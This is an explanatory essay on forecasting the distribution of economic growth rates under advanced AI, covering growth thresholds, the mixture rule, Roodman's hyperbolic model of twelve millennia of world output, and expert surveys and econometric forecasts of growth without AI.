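# Forecasting the probability distribution of economic growth rates under advanced AI

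## What a growth forecast under AI has to specify

Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, so steadily that most long-range forecasts assume the trend will continue. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can replace human workers in most or all economically useful tasks, makes that assumption harder to defend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one economist's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. There is also a serious argument that growth will fall toward zero this century if advanced AI isn't developed.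 With outcomes this far apart, a single best guess is of little use, and some forecasters give probabilities over a range of growth rates.

A forecast such as "a 10% chance of 30% growth" means very little unless it specifies what is growing, where, over how long, by what date and on which assumptions.

### What grows

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that one country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world. All growth rates here are adjusted for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also describes GWP as the number of people in the world times their average income, so GWP growth is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. GWP has grown at about 3% a year since 1900, while output per person in the leading countries has grown at 2%. The gap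 comes partly from population growth and partly from catch-up growth, in which poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use.

The choice of economy matters because current growth forecasts differ widely between economies. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The same forecast put growth at 2.3% in the United States and 7.0% in India (后, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, Yicai, 2026).

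All of these are statistical agencies' figures, and a forecast of very fast growth has to assume that the agencies can still measure output well. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, make this assumption explicit by defining output as what agencies would measure under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new kinds of products included and prices sampled often enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, a few respondents wonder whether production in outer space would count toward US GDP, or whether the United States would still exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, has said his main forecast is 5% growth until extinction. A distribution over growth rates has no natural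 place for extinction, so a forecaster who takes it seriously has to state its probability separately.

### Rates, doubling times and thresholds

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the size of an economy over decades. The usual way to show this is the doubling time, the number of years an economy growing at a constant rate takes to double. If *g* is the yearly rate as a fraction (0.02 for 2%), the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

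| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 706 |

Even one percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference to the eventual size of the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the US economy would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 at 2.5% growth and $54.7 trillion, about a quarter more, at 3.5%.

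The bottom row of the table is the usual threshold for "explosive growth", GWP growth above 30% a year, which is about ten times the present rate. Davidson illustrates this with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Stagnation means growth in output per person falling well below 2%, toward zero, but it has no agreed cut-off. In the longer study behind that summary, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson sets the cut-off at an average of 1.5% a year for the world, which he takes to correspond to about 1% in the leading countries. He classes growth from 1.5% to 5% as ordinary and growth from 5% to 30% as marked acceleration.

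A high growth rate also has to last for some time before it amounts to much. Economists distinguish a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output, from a lasting rise in the growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts several published forecasts to annual rates, including one of a 7% gain in output over ten years. That comes to 0.68% a year for a decade, after which growth in the paper's scenario returns to its old trend and the economy stays 7% larger than it would have been. The speed of a level effect matters too. If automation doubled output over twenty years, it would contribute about 3.5% a year, which few people would call an explosion. The same doubling over two years would produce growth of 41% a year, above the 30% threshold, but only for those two years.

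### The place and the period

The main forecasts differ on nearly all of these choices. The table includes two that later sections discuss: a model by David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, which extrapolates from the long-run history of output, and a 2018 survey of economists by Christensen and colleagues.

| Forecast | Whose output | What has to happen, or what the forecaster estimates | When |
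|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, headline question | World, total | Growth above 30% a year | By 2100 |
| Davidson, detailed estimates | World, per person | Growth above 30% for more than ten years | Starting before 2100 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World, total | One year at more than 130% of the highest earlier year | By 2100 |
| Roodman's model | World, total | The first year of growth above 30% | The date is itself the forecast |
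| Christensen's survey | World, per person | Average growth over the whole period | To 2100 |
| Karger and colleagues | United States, total | Average growth over five years | 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 |

A forecast of whether growth will exceed 30% in some year by 2100 is different from a forecast of average growth to 2100. Suppose output grows by 2% in every year from 2026 to 2100 except one, when it grows by 30%. The average over the 74 years is 2.3%, which would not look unusual. Ten such years would raise it to 5.4%, but an economy growing at 5.4% every year would have the same average without ever coming near 30%. No formula converts a probability about the average into a probability about the peak, because the answer depends on the path of growth. In Davidson's detailed version, the explosive stretch only has to begin before 2100. If it began in 2095, it would count in full, though only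 five of its years would enter an average that stopped at 2100.

Five-year averages also hide peaks, though less severely. Four years of 2% growth and one of 30% average out at 7%. Averaging across countries hides peaks further. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% while everyone else grew by 3%, GWP growth would be just under 10%. A forecast of explosive growth for one country is therefore a much weaker claim than a forecast of it for the world. Baselines differ too, so 4% growth is a more striking prediction for the United States than for the world, which already grows faster than the United States.

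Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold at 130% of the previous maximum, which prevents a recovery from a crash from counting as explosive growth. If a war or a pandemic cut GWP from 100 to 70 and it climbed back to 95 the next year, growth over that year would be 36%. That would pass the ordinary test for an explosion, even though the world would still be poorer than it was before the crash. The two definitions differ only after output has fallen, so a forecaster who thinks advanced AI might also bring disasters has good reason to prefer the stricter one.

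### Reading a distribution

Forecasters usually describe a distribution by its quantiles. The forecaster thinks actual growth has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below the 50th percentile, or median, and a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is therefore an 80% interval. Karger and colleagues asked for the median on every economic outcome and for the 10th and 90th percentiles on selected questions, including GDP growth.

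Three quantiles don't show how much probability a forecaster gives to extreme outcomes. Two forecasters can publish the same three numbers, with 4% as the 90th percentile, even if one rules out growth above 5% and the other believes there is a 9% chance of 30% growth. It is much better to ask directly for the probabilities of explosive growth and collapse, the cases that matter most here.

A growth forecast also has to specify what it assumes, if anything. In an unconditional forecast, the forecaster weighs every possibility they can think of. A conditional forecast assumes something, such as rapid progress in AI, and describes growth only in that case. Karger and colleagues collected both kinds. They described three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked for the probability of each, along with growth forecasts for each scenario and overall.

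The mixture rule connects the two. Divide the future into cases that do not overlap and that together cover everything. The total probability of an outcome is then the sum, over the cases, of the probability of the case times the probability of the outcome within it:

P(growth > *x*) = P(case 1) × P(growth > *x* | case 1) + P(case 2) × P(growth > *x* | case 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". In an example with invented numbers, advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time. Explosive growth has a 40% chance if AI arrives in time and a 1% chance if it does not, so its total probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 20.5%.

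Averaging forecasts across scenarios, weighted by each scenario's probability, works for probabilities and means but not for medians and other quantiles. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a world in which growth stays close to 2% and a 20% chance of one in which it is spread around 20%. The weighted average of the two medians is 5.6%, which is roughly the overall mean but isn't typical of either world. The median of the combined distribution is still about 2%, because most of the probability is there, while its 90th percentile is 20%. A forecaster can therefore publish a median close to the historical trend and still consider a drastic acceleration a real possibility.

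The rule also helps catch inconsistent answers, because a forecaster's overall median must lie between the lowest and highest of their medians for the separate cases. Karger and colleagues checked whether respondents' scenario probabilities added up to one and whether their conditional forecasts fitted their unconditional ones, and wrote to those who failed so that they could revise.

The probability that two events both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities only if the events are independent, meaning that learning one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose two obstacles each have a 50% chance of not materialising. The chance of meeting neither is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together or not at all, and zero if exactly one of them always occurs. Whether or not two events are independent, the probability of both is the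 probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. Davidson's estimate of explosive growth has this form, with advanced AI as the first event.

### Why AI matters to growth theory

The case for putting real probability on 30% growth, a rate the world economy has never come near, rests on what economists call accumulable inputs. An input is accumulable if producing more output leads to more of the input. Machines are the standard example, since a country that produces more can set more aside to build machines, which then raise output further. Human workers were once accumulable too, because more food meant more surviving children. Davidson says this link ended in developed countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

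Since then machines have accumulated, while the supply of people to work with them has not grown in response to output. Davidson uses laptops as an example. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most from them raises output. Another billion helps somewhat less, and by the tenth billion there is hardly anyone left to use them. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) make the general point that capital accumulates along with output, labour does not, and the scarcer of the two limits production.

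Suppose that people can also build AI systems able to do any work that a person could do with the laptop. There is then no shortage of users, because an economy can accumulate labour by investing. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can make more machines unaided. The stock of machines then grows each year by *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output reinvested, *A* is one machine's yearly output, measured in machines, and *d* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. If a quarter of output is reinvested, each machine produces the equivalent of one machine a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is 20% a year without any new invention. If *A* also keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating.

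This result is conditional, and Trammell and Korinek decline to attach probabilities to it. A forecaster has to answer three more questions to get from the model to a probability distribution.

One question is whether AI that can do the work will exist, and by when. The answer depends heavily on how that AI is defined. Davidson's benchmark is a "virtual worker" that can do anything a top-quality person could do working remotely. Karger and colleagues count a capability as achieved only when an AI system can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. A less demanding definition would be met earlier, but meeting it would give less reason to expect fast growth afterwards.

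A forecast also has to specify what share of tasks AI takes over and how much the economy depends on the rest. An AI system might design houses at no cost, but if bricklayers still lay bricks at their old pace, the number of houses will hardly rise. Davidson thinks AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories, before growth exploded.

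The last question is whether regulation, or public opposition more broadly, will keep the technology from spreading. Karger and colleagues separated this from capability by telling respondents that their scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting it into existing businesses might delay its use. The two are harder to separate in practice, because a law that stops companies from training larger models changes the answer about capability. Regulation can also change the range of tasks, as would a rule that only a licensed doctor may make a diagnosis. A forecaster who guesses three separate probabilities and multiplies them assumes that the answers are independent, but learning one changes the odds on the others.

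## Roodman's model: a distribution drawn from twelve thousand years of output

A forecaster can avoid questions about capability, tasks and regulation by looking only at the record of growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) does this by fitting one equation to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE and running it forward from 2019. In the median run, world output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't believe output can be infinite, and much of the paper is about why an equation that fits the past well gives an impossible projection.

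The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended checking any forecast based on the details of a case (an inside view) against the record of similar cases (an outside view). The inside view here is that population growth will slow, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman offers his model as the outside view, to be considered alongside the inside view, not to replace it. He posted the paper to a preprint archive in May 2026, but the text is still dated June 15, 2020, and the data end in 2019.

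### The record of output

The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The starting value is 4 million people times $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For the years before 1500, Roodman takes population from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison's income estimates for that period cover only the years 1 and 1000, so Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

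Average growth rates calculated from these figures rise about a thousandfold, though not in the last fifty years:

| Period | Output at the start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| 1–1000 CE | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1500–1820 | 274 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 741 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 5,318 | 4.9% |
| 1970–2019 | 13,751 | 3.5% |

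### Why growth would rise with output

The usual explanation starts with ideas. Unlike a plough, the design for a plough can be used by any number of farmers at once, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. A larger economy has more people to make discoveries and more money to spend on research.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for general readers, Roodman (2020) uses the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles the first three inputs, which is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If technology doubles as well, each copy is twice as productive and output quadruples. With four times as much to reinvest, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold. In the generation after that, output would rise 49-fold.

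Standard growth models rule out this runaway by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Roodman shows that if every input responds to output instead, the economy almost always accelerates or decays rather than growing steadily.

Michael Kremer, an economist, found some historical evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. He compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Davidson reports that the regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but population may not be the cause. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals for farming than Australia, which might be enough to explain why farming came later to Australia.

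### The equation and how Roodman fits it

Leaving chance aside, the growth rate in the model depends only on the level of output, *Y*:

growth rate = *sY*^*B* + *δ*

Here *s* reflects how much of their output people reinvest and how productive the investment is, and *δ* is a constant rate of depreciation, which is estimated to be tiny. The important number is *B*, the scale effect. The growth rate is constant if *B* is zero and rises as the economy gets larger if *B* is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

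At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes about seven and the one after that less than five. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 31 years, which is why output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

History also contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman adds a random term. Over a very short time *dt*, output changes by

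*dY* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) *dt* + *σ*√(*Y* · *Y*^(1+*B*)) *dW*

The part in brackets is output multiplied by the growth rate from the first equation. *dW* is a tiny random step up or down, and *σ* sets the size of the steps. Since growth depends on the level of output, a shock also affects later growth, so an early plague can delay an industrial takeoff by centuries.

Roodman uses the square root mainly for convenience, because it gives the equation an exact solution. He concedes that this fixed form may overstate or understate how random history has been. It does seem to overstate the randomness of recent decades. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted values imply yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 10% of output, while annual growth in his data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950.

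Roodman fits the equation by maximum likelihood. For any choice of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ*, the solution gives a probability distribution for each data point, given the previous point and the number of years between them. He picks the values that make the actual sequence most probable, weighting the oldest points about a third as much as modern ones. The method can handle a gap of 5,000 years at one end of the series and nine years at the other.

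Two further choices shift the result by decades. Roodman prefers to start the data in 10,000 BCE, well after the birth of language, though rough estimates go back a million years. He also keeps only about one figure per decade after 1950, because yearly figures reflect short-term swings around the trend.

| Data | Scale effect *B* | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
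| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

### From simulated futures to a distribution

To get a distribution, Roodman simulates 10,000 futures that all start from output in 2019. Each has its own sequence of random steps and slightly different values of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ*, drawn from the range consistent with the fit. Ranking the futures by output in a given year produces the percentiles for that year. The first year of growth above 30% in each future likewise gives a distribution of dates, for which Davidson reports a median of 2043 and an 80% interval from 2034 to 2065. In the model, output becomes infinite a few years after growth passes 30%.

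Starting from 2019, Roodman's model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. This is not a realistic estimate, because it assumes the equation will continue to hold. The simulations account for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is a far more likely reason for output to stay finite.

The apparent inevitability also depends on the starting point. In the version that uses all the data back to a million years ago, 98% of the paths that begin at that point never take off.

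### Too slow for the industrial revolution, too fast for the present

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths that start in 10,000 BCE. This is partly to be expected, since Roodman fitted the equation to the same figures. In a harder test, he refitted the model for each date using only earlier data, simulated forward, and checked where actual output fell among the results. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier record implied. Since 1960 the percentiles have been low. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would be scattered at random, but they come in runs.

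The last sixty years of growth matter most for the forecast. The model's random steps are independent, so those years of disappointing growth count as bad luck that is now over, and the model predicts that growth will return at once to the rate that goes with today's level of output. Davidson calculates that rate as 7.1% for 2019. In Roodman's data, 1964 is the only year since 1950 with faster growth.

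A simplified version of the model, without shocks or depreciation, shows how much this matters. In it, output becomes infinite after 1/(*Bg*) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. If *g* is 7.1%, that takes about 25 years, close to Roodman's median. If *g* is 3.5%, the actual average from 2010 to 2019, it takes about 52 years, which moves the date to 2071. Starting from 7.1%, growth would have reached about 10% by 2026, whereas the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for that year.

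Davidson built an alternative that starts from the world's actual growth rate. He divides history into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6, and lists how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project forward, he multiplies the current rate by a change drawn at random from the list, with recent changes more likely to be drawn, and repeats. The median date for growth above 30% moves from 2043 to 2093. The model still assigns a 10% chance to such growth by 2036, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson doesn't take the exact figures seriously and thinks they err on the late side, because he expects some return to the older trend.

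### The demographic transition

Neither model accounts for the most likely reason that growth stopped accelerating, the demographic transition. Around 1880, falling family sizes in the leading countries broke the link from output to population. Until then, more output had also meant more people to come up with ideas. Machines and technology still accumulate as output grows, but Davidson finds that under realistic assumptions these two alone are not enough to make growth accelerate.

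The timing fits well. Growth per person in the leading countries has been roughly constant since about 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall. World output began to fall behind Roodman's model around 1960. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

An earlier forecast of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly announced that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth began to slow just eight years later. A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that such a failure needs little explanation, since models that fit early growth normally stop working. The essay partly answers this by noting that growth in total output has slowed much less than population growth, partly because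 China and other poor countries have been catching up. But Roodman admits that this catch-up growth is limited.

The feedback could still have been real before the transition, as Davidson argues in a forum post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the growth models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. These models are consistent with steady growth since 1880, and they also imply that growth can accelerate whenever extra output leads to extra people, as it once did.

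### Smooth acceleration or a single step

The argument so far depends on growth having accelerated smoothly over thousands of years. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) compares that reading with another, in which output grew at a slow, steady rate until about 1500, shifted to a much faster rate over the four centuries around the industrial revolution, and then stayed there. If the second reading is right, there is no long trend of acceleration to project.

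Telling the two apart requires good estimates of growth in ancient times, and Garfinkel devotes much of the paper to whether anyone has them. Roodman's margins of error are 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and still 25% for 1700. To test whether errors of this size would matter, Roodman refitted the model twice, once with all his figures lowered and once with them raised, changing the oldest figures the most. The median date of infinite output moved only to 2050 with the lower figures and 2043 with the higher ones.

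This is a good answer to the worry that ancient economies were larger or smaller than the estimates. It is a much weaker answer to doubts about the curve's shape, because moving every figure in the same direction largely preserves the pattern between neighbouring dates. Roodman's method of filling gaps in the income data may also hide real swings. In his series, average world income falls across the century of the Black Death, though historians think incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

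Roodman replied in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, the value Kremer found for population, even though any value above zero is enough to send output to infinity. He is right about the mathematics, but a positive estimate of *B* is not enough to tell which history is correct. A step change would produce one too, since growth would have been slow while output was small and fast once it was large.

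The other evidence is mixed. Output was at the 95th percentile in 1820, which points to a break. But when the research group AI Impacts plotted output against doubling time, it found the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend, though its *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) calls the analysis very crude. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post about the dispute, judges smooth acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Davidson leans toward smooth acceleration but accepts that something important changed around the industrial revolution.

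Even if the step-change reading is correct, another step could follow. The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of such steps and tentatively predicts that the next will come by 2100 and leave the world economy doubling every two weeks or faster. Davidson doubts that anyone can date the next step from so few examples. He also doubts that anyone can rule one out, because people in 1600 may have been unable to imagine later industrial methods.

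### Using the result in a forecast

Output is the model's only variable, so AI could affect the projected dates only through the output data. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for a new explosion, but this is his judgement rather than a result of the model. Davidson argues that AI able to replace workers and researchers would restore the broken feedback, because extra output would again fund extra minds. If he is right, Roodman's fit is some guide to what might follow the arrival of such AI, though not to when or whether it will arrive.

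The model is also a poor source for the probability of collapse. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable downward as well as upward. When he adds natural resources to a more detailed simulation and lets growth deplete them, output shoots up and then crashes to almost nothing. The one-variable model leaves out natural resources, and practically all its paths from 2019 lead up.

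The long record is most useful against the argument that 30% growth can't happen because it never has. In 1700, after thousands of years of growth below half a percent, growth of 4.9% a year would have seemed just as impossible. That is a reason to give 30% growth a probability above zero, but it doesn't determine how high that probability should be.

Roodman's equation gives a 90% chance of explosive growth by 2065, but the mixture rule also requires the probability that growth will follow the equation from now on, which the model doesn't provide. If a forecaster puts that probability at 20%, the equation contributes 18 percentage points to the total chance of explosive growth, before other cases are added. At 2%, it contributes 1.8 points. The choice between 2% and 20% depends mostly on whether AI will take the place of the missing people, and better figures for ancient output would do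 little to settle it.

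## Forecasts without advanced AI, and the case for stagnation

The mixture rule also requires a distribution for the case in which advanced AI never arrives, or arrives too late to affect growth this century. Official forecasts are of limited use here because most give only a single path. Karger and colleagues put the typical long-run forecast of US GDP growth from government agencies and private forecasters at 1.7% a year. The US Social Security Administration projects growth up to 75 years ahead, mostly without any measure of uncertainty, according to NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Climate economists have done much of the research on full distributions, because carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 will depend heavily on economic output.

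### What growth economists expected

In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey of growth economists alongside a statistical forecast. They forecast that world output per person would grow by an average of 2.1% a year up to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*. If the distribution is normal, there is about a two-thirds chance that average growth will be between 1.0% and 3.2%.

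Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues describe the survey in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*. Starting in the summer of 2014, the researchers approached 25 growth economists, and 13 gave complete answers for the period to 2100. The researchers asked each economist for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average yearly growth in GDP per person for the world, the United States, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries, over both 2010–2050 and 2010–2100. They then averaged the economists' figures at each percentile and fitted a normal curve to the averages.

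The economists' answers are a reasonable rough forecast for a world without advanced AI. They were not told to leave AI out, so strictly speaking the forecast is unconditional. But the 90th percentile of the fitted curve is 3.5%, which suggests that few of them gave much weight to anything like advanced AI.

The economists disagreed a good deal. Eleven had answered by mid-2015, and the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives a fitted curve for each. The most pessimistic curve has a mean of 0.6% and the most optimistic 4.3%. The economists also differed in how confident they were. One curve has a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, and another has 2.16.

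### Where the tails come from

The published curve implies about a 3% chance that average growth per person to 2100 falls below zero, a 16% chance that it falls below 1%, and a 0.4% chance that it exceeds 5%. Only the 16% figure is based largely on the economists' forecasts. They gave no percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so the other two figures depend mainly on the choice of a normal curve, which has very thin tails.

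Averaging the percentiles thins the tails further. It treats the economists as if they all had roughly the same distribution in mind and differed by accident. The alternative is to apply the mixture rule and give each of the eleven early respondents a one-in-eleven chance of being right:

| Average growth per person to 2100 | Published curve | Eleven early answers, averaged | Eleven early answers, mixed |
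|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Below 1% | 16% | 13% | 15% |
| Above 5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5% |

The two methods give nearly the same probability of growth below 1%, but mixing makes growth below zero about three times as likely as averaging does, and growth above 5% about five times as likely. In the mixture, the most pessimistic economist accounts for over half of the lower tail and the most optimistic for over half of the upper tail. A forecaster may have good reasons to discount both economists' forecasts, but averaging discounts them even when there are none.

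The upper tail matters most to anyone using the curve as a complete forecast. Ten years of 30% growth, and 2% growth in every other year, would bring the average from 2010 to 2100 to 4.8%, and the curve gives a 0.7% chance of an average at least that high. Anyone who thinks such a decade has even a 5% chance needs a separate scenario for it. In a forecast that assumes no advanced AI, the thin upper tail matters little, and the lower tail is the main concern.

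### A model of 113 countries

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, rely on data instead of opinion. They take GDP per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017 and smooth away fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which removes ordinary booms and recessions. Their model then splits each country's output per person, in logarithms, into two parts:

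log output per person = *f* + *c*

Here *f* is a global factor that all countries share, and *c* is the country's distance from it. In the very long run, *c* drifts back toward a common average, so poor countries tend to catch up. The time for half the gap between *c* and that average to close has a 90% interval of 78 to 502 years.

The model's median forecast for growth in world output per person over the next hundred years is 2.0% a year, with a 67% interval from 1.1% to 3.0%. For the United States, the interval is 0.7% to 2.6%.

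The model's 67% interval for the global factor's average growth over a hundred years is 1.8 points wide. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the interval would be only about two-thirds of a point wide, because the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points and the average of a hundred independent shocks would have a standard deviation of only 0.33. The model's interval is wider because growth also has an underlying trend, which drifts. A departure from the average trend takes about a century to fade by half, so a slowdown in the 2030s would probably still be holding growth down in the 2090s. The average itself is also uncertain.

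Averaging across countries doesn't narrow the forecast interval much either. In the model, the interval is 1.9 points wide for the world and 2.2 for a typical country. If a hundred equally large countries grew independently, the interval for their average would be a tenth as wide as the interval for any one of them. The global factor is the main reason the world's interval isn't narrower. The correlation between two countries' growth over fifty years averages 0.59, but falls to 0.08 once the global factor is removed.

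Some countries are more closely correlated than the global factor alone would imply. The model uses the data to sort countries into 25 groups, and those groups into ten larger ones. France and the Netherlands have an estimated correlation of 0.97. *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2013), an early plan for the survey, proposed accounting for correlation between regions by asking economists how their forecasts for other regions would change if the United States grew quickly or slowly.

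The width of the world interval depends mostly on how far the global trend can move. Müller and his co-authors had to start from an assumption about this, and 118 years of data barely changed it. When they halve the assumed size of the trend's movements, the 67% interval for the world narrows to 1.5–2.9%, and when they raise it by half, the interval widens to 0.7–3.1%. They say their choice seems reasonable to them but that others might choose differently.

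They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977 and forecasting the following decades. Relative to the global factor, about half of the countries fell below the 25th percentile of their forecasts, where a well-calibrated model would put about a quarter. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better. The test covers at most 40 years, so it provides little evidence about how the model performs over a century.

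The model's interval is very close to the survey's, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both forecasts rely on data from the same century. The survey gave its respondents historical growth rates for 1900–2000. That period included two world wars and the Great Depression, but growth per person in the leading countries always returned to roughly 2%. These data provide little basis for forecasting growth if the next century is fundamentally different.

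### A later survey and its limits

Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, asked more directly about the tails. In 2019 and 2020, ten growth economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Charles Jones, gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for output per person in rich countries as far ahead as 2300. Nine also answered eleven test questions with known answers, such as China's growth rate from 1980 to 2017. The researchers gave weight only to the six of them whose stated uncertainty matched the known answers acceptably well.

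In the combined forecast, the 1st percentile for long-run growth is −0.6% a year and the 99th is +4.4%. Growth of −0.6% a year would leave people more than 80% poorer after 280 years.

The same researchers used these answers to trim the model of Müller and his co-authors, which in its extreme tails produced growth above 5% a year until 2300. That would multiply income by more than 800,000 and leave the average person with over $10 billion a year. No country in their historical data has sustained even 3% a year for a century. They therefore set limits on growth based on the most extreme rates any country has recorded over each length of time, or on the economists' extremes where those were wider. The limits affect less than 1% of the simulated values in each tail.

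This trimming makes sense if the future resembles the past. But the trimmed distribution is not evidence against explosive growth, because the researchers chose what to cut based on the absence of such growth in the past.

### Why growth could fade

A statistical model allows the trend to fall but offers no reason why it would. The theory that ideas get harder to find, known as semi-endogenous growth theory, does offer one. In its simplest form,

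growth rate of technology = *θR* / *A*^*β*

where *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, *θ* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is above zero, each advance makes the next one more expensive. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, *R* has to grow as fast as *A*^*β*, which means *β* times as fast as *A*. Turning this around gives

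long-run growth of technology = growth of research effort / *β*

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that *β* is about 3.1 for the US economy. Technology therefore grows at about 0.32 times the rate of research effort. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3%. If effort grows by 1%, technology eventually grows by 0.3%, and if effort stops growing, technology eventually stops growing too.

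The word "eventually" is important, because growth doesn't stop on the day the number of researchers levels off. The equation gives these paths for an economy whose research effort has been growing by 4% a year and then changes course:

| New growth of research effort | Technology growth at the start | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
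| 1% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| −1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |

Bloom and colleagues based their case on research effort, which by their measure has grown about 23-fold in the United States since the 1930s, or roughly 4% a year, without any lasting increase in productivity growth. They found the same pattern in individual industries. Doubling the density of computer chips at the regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

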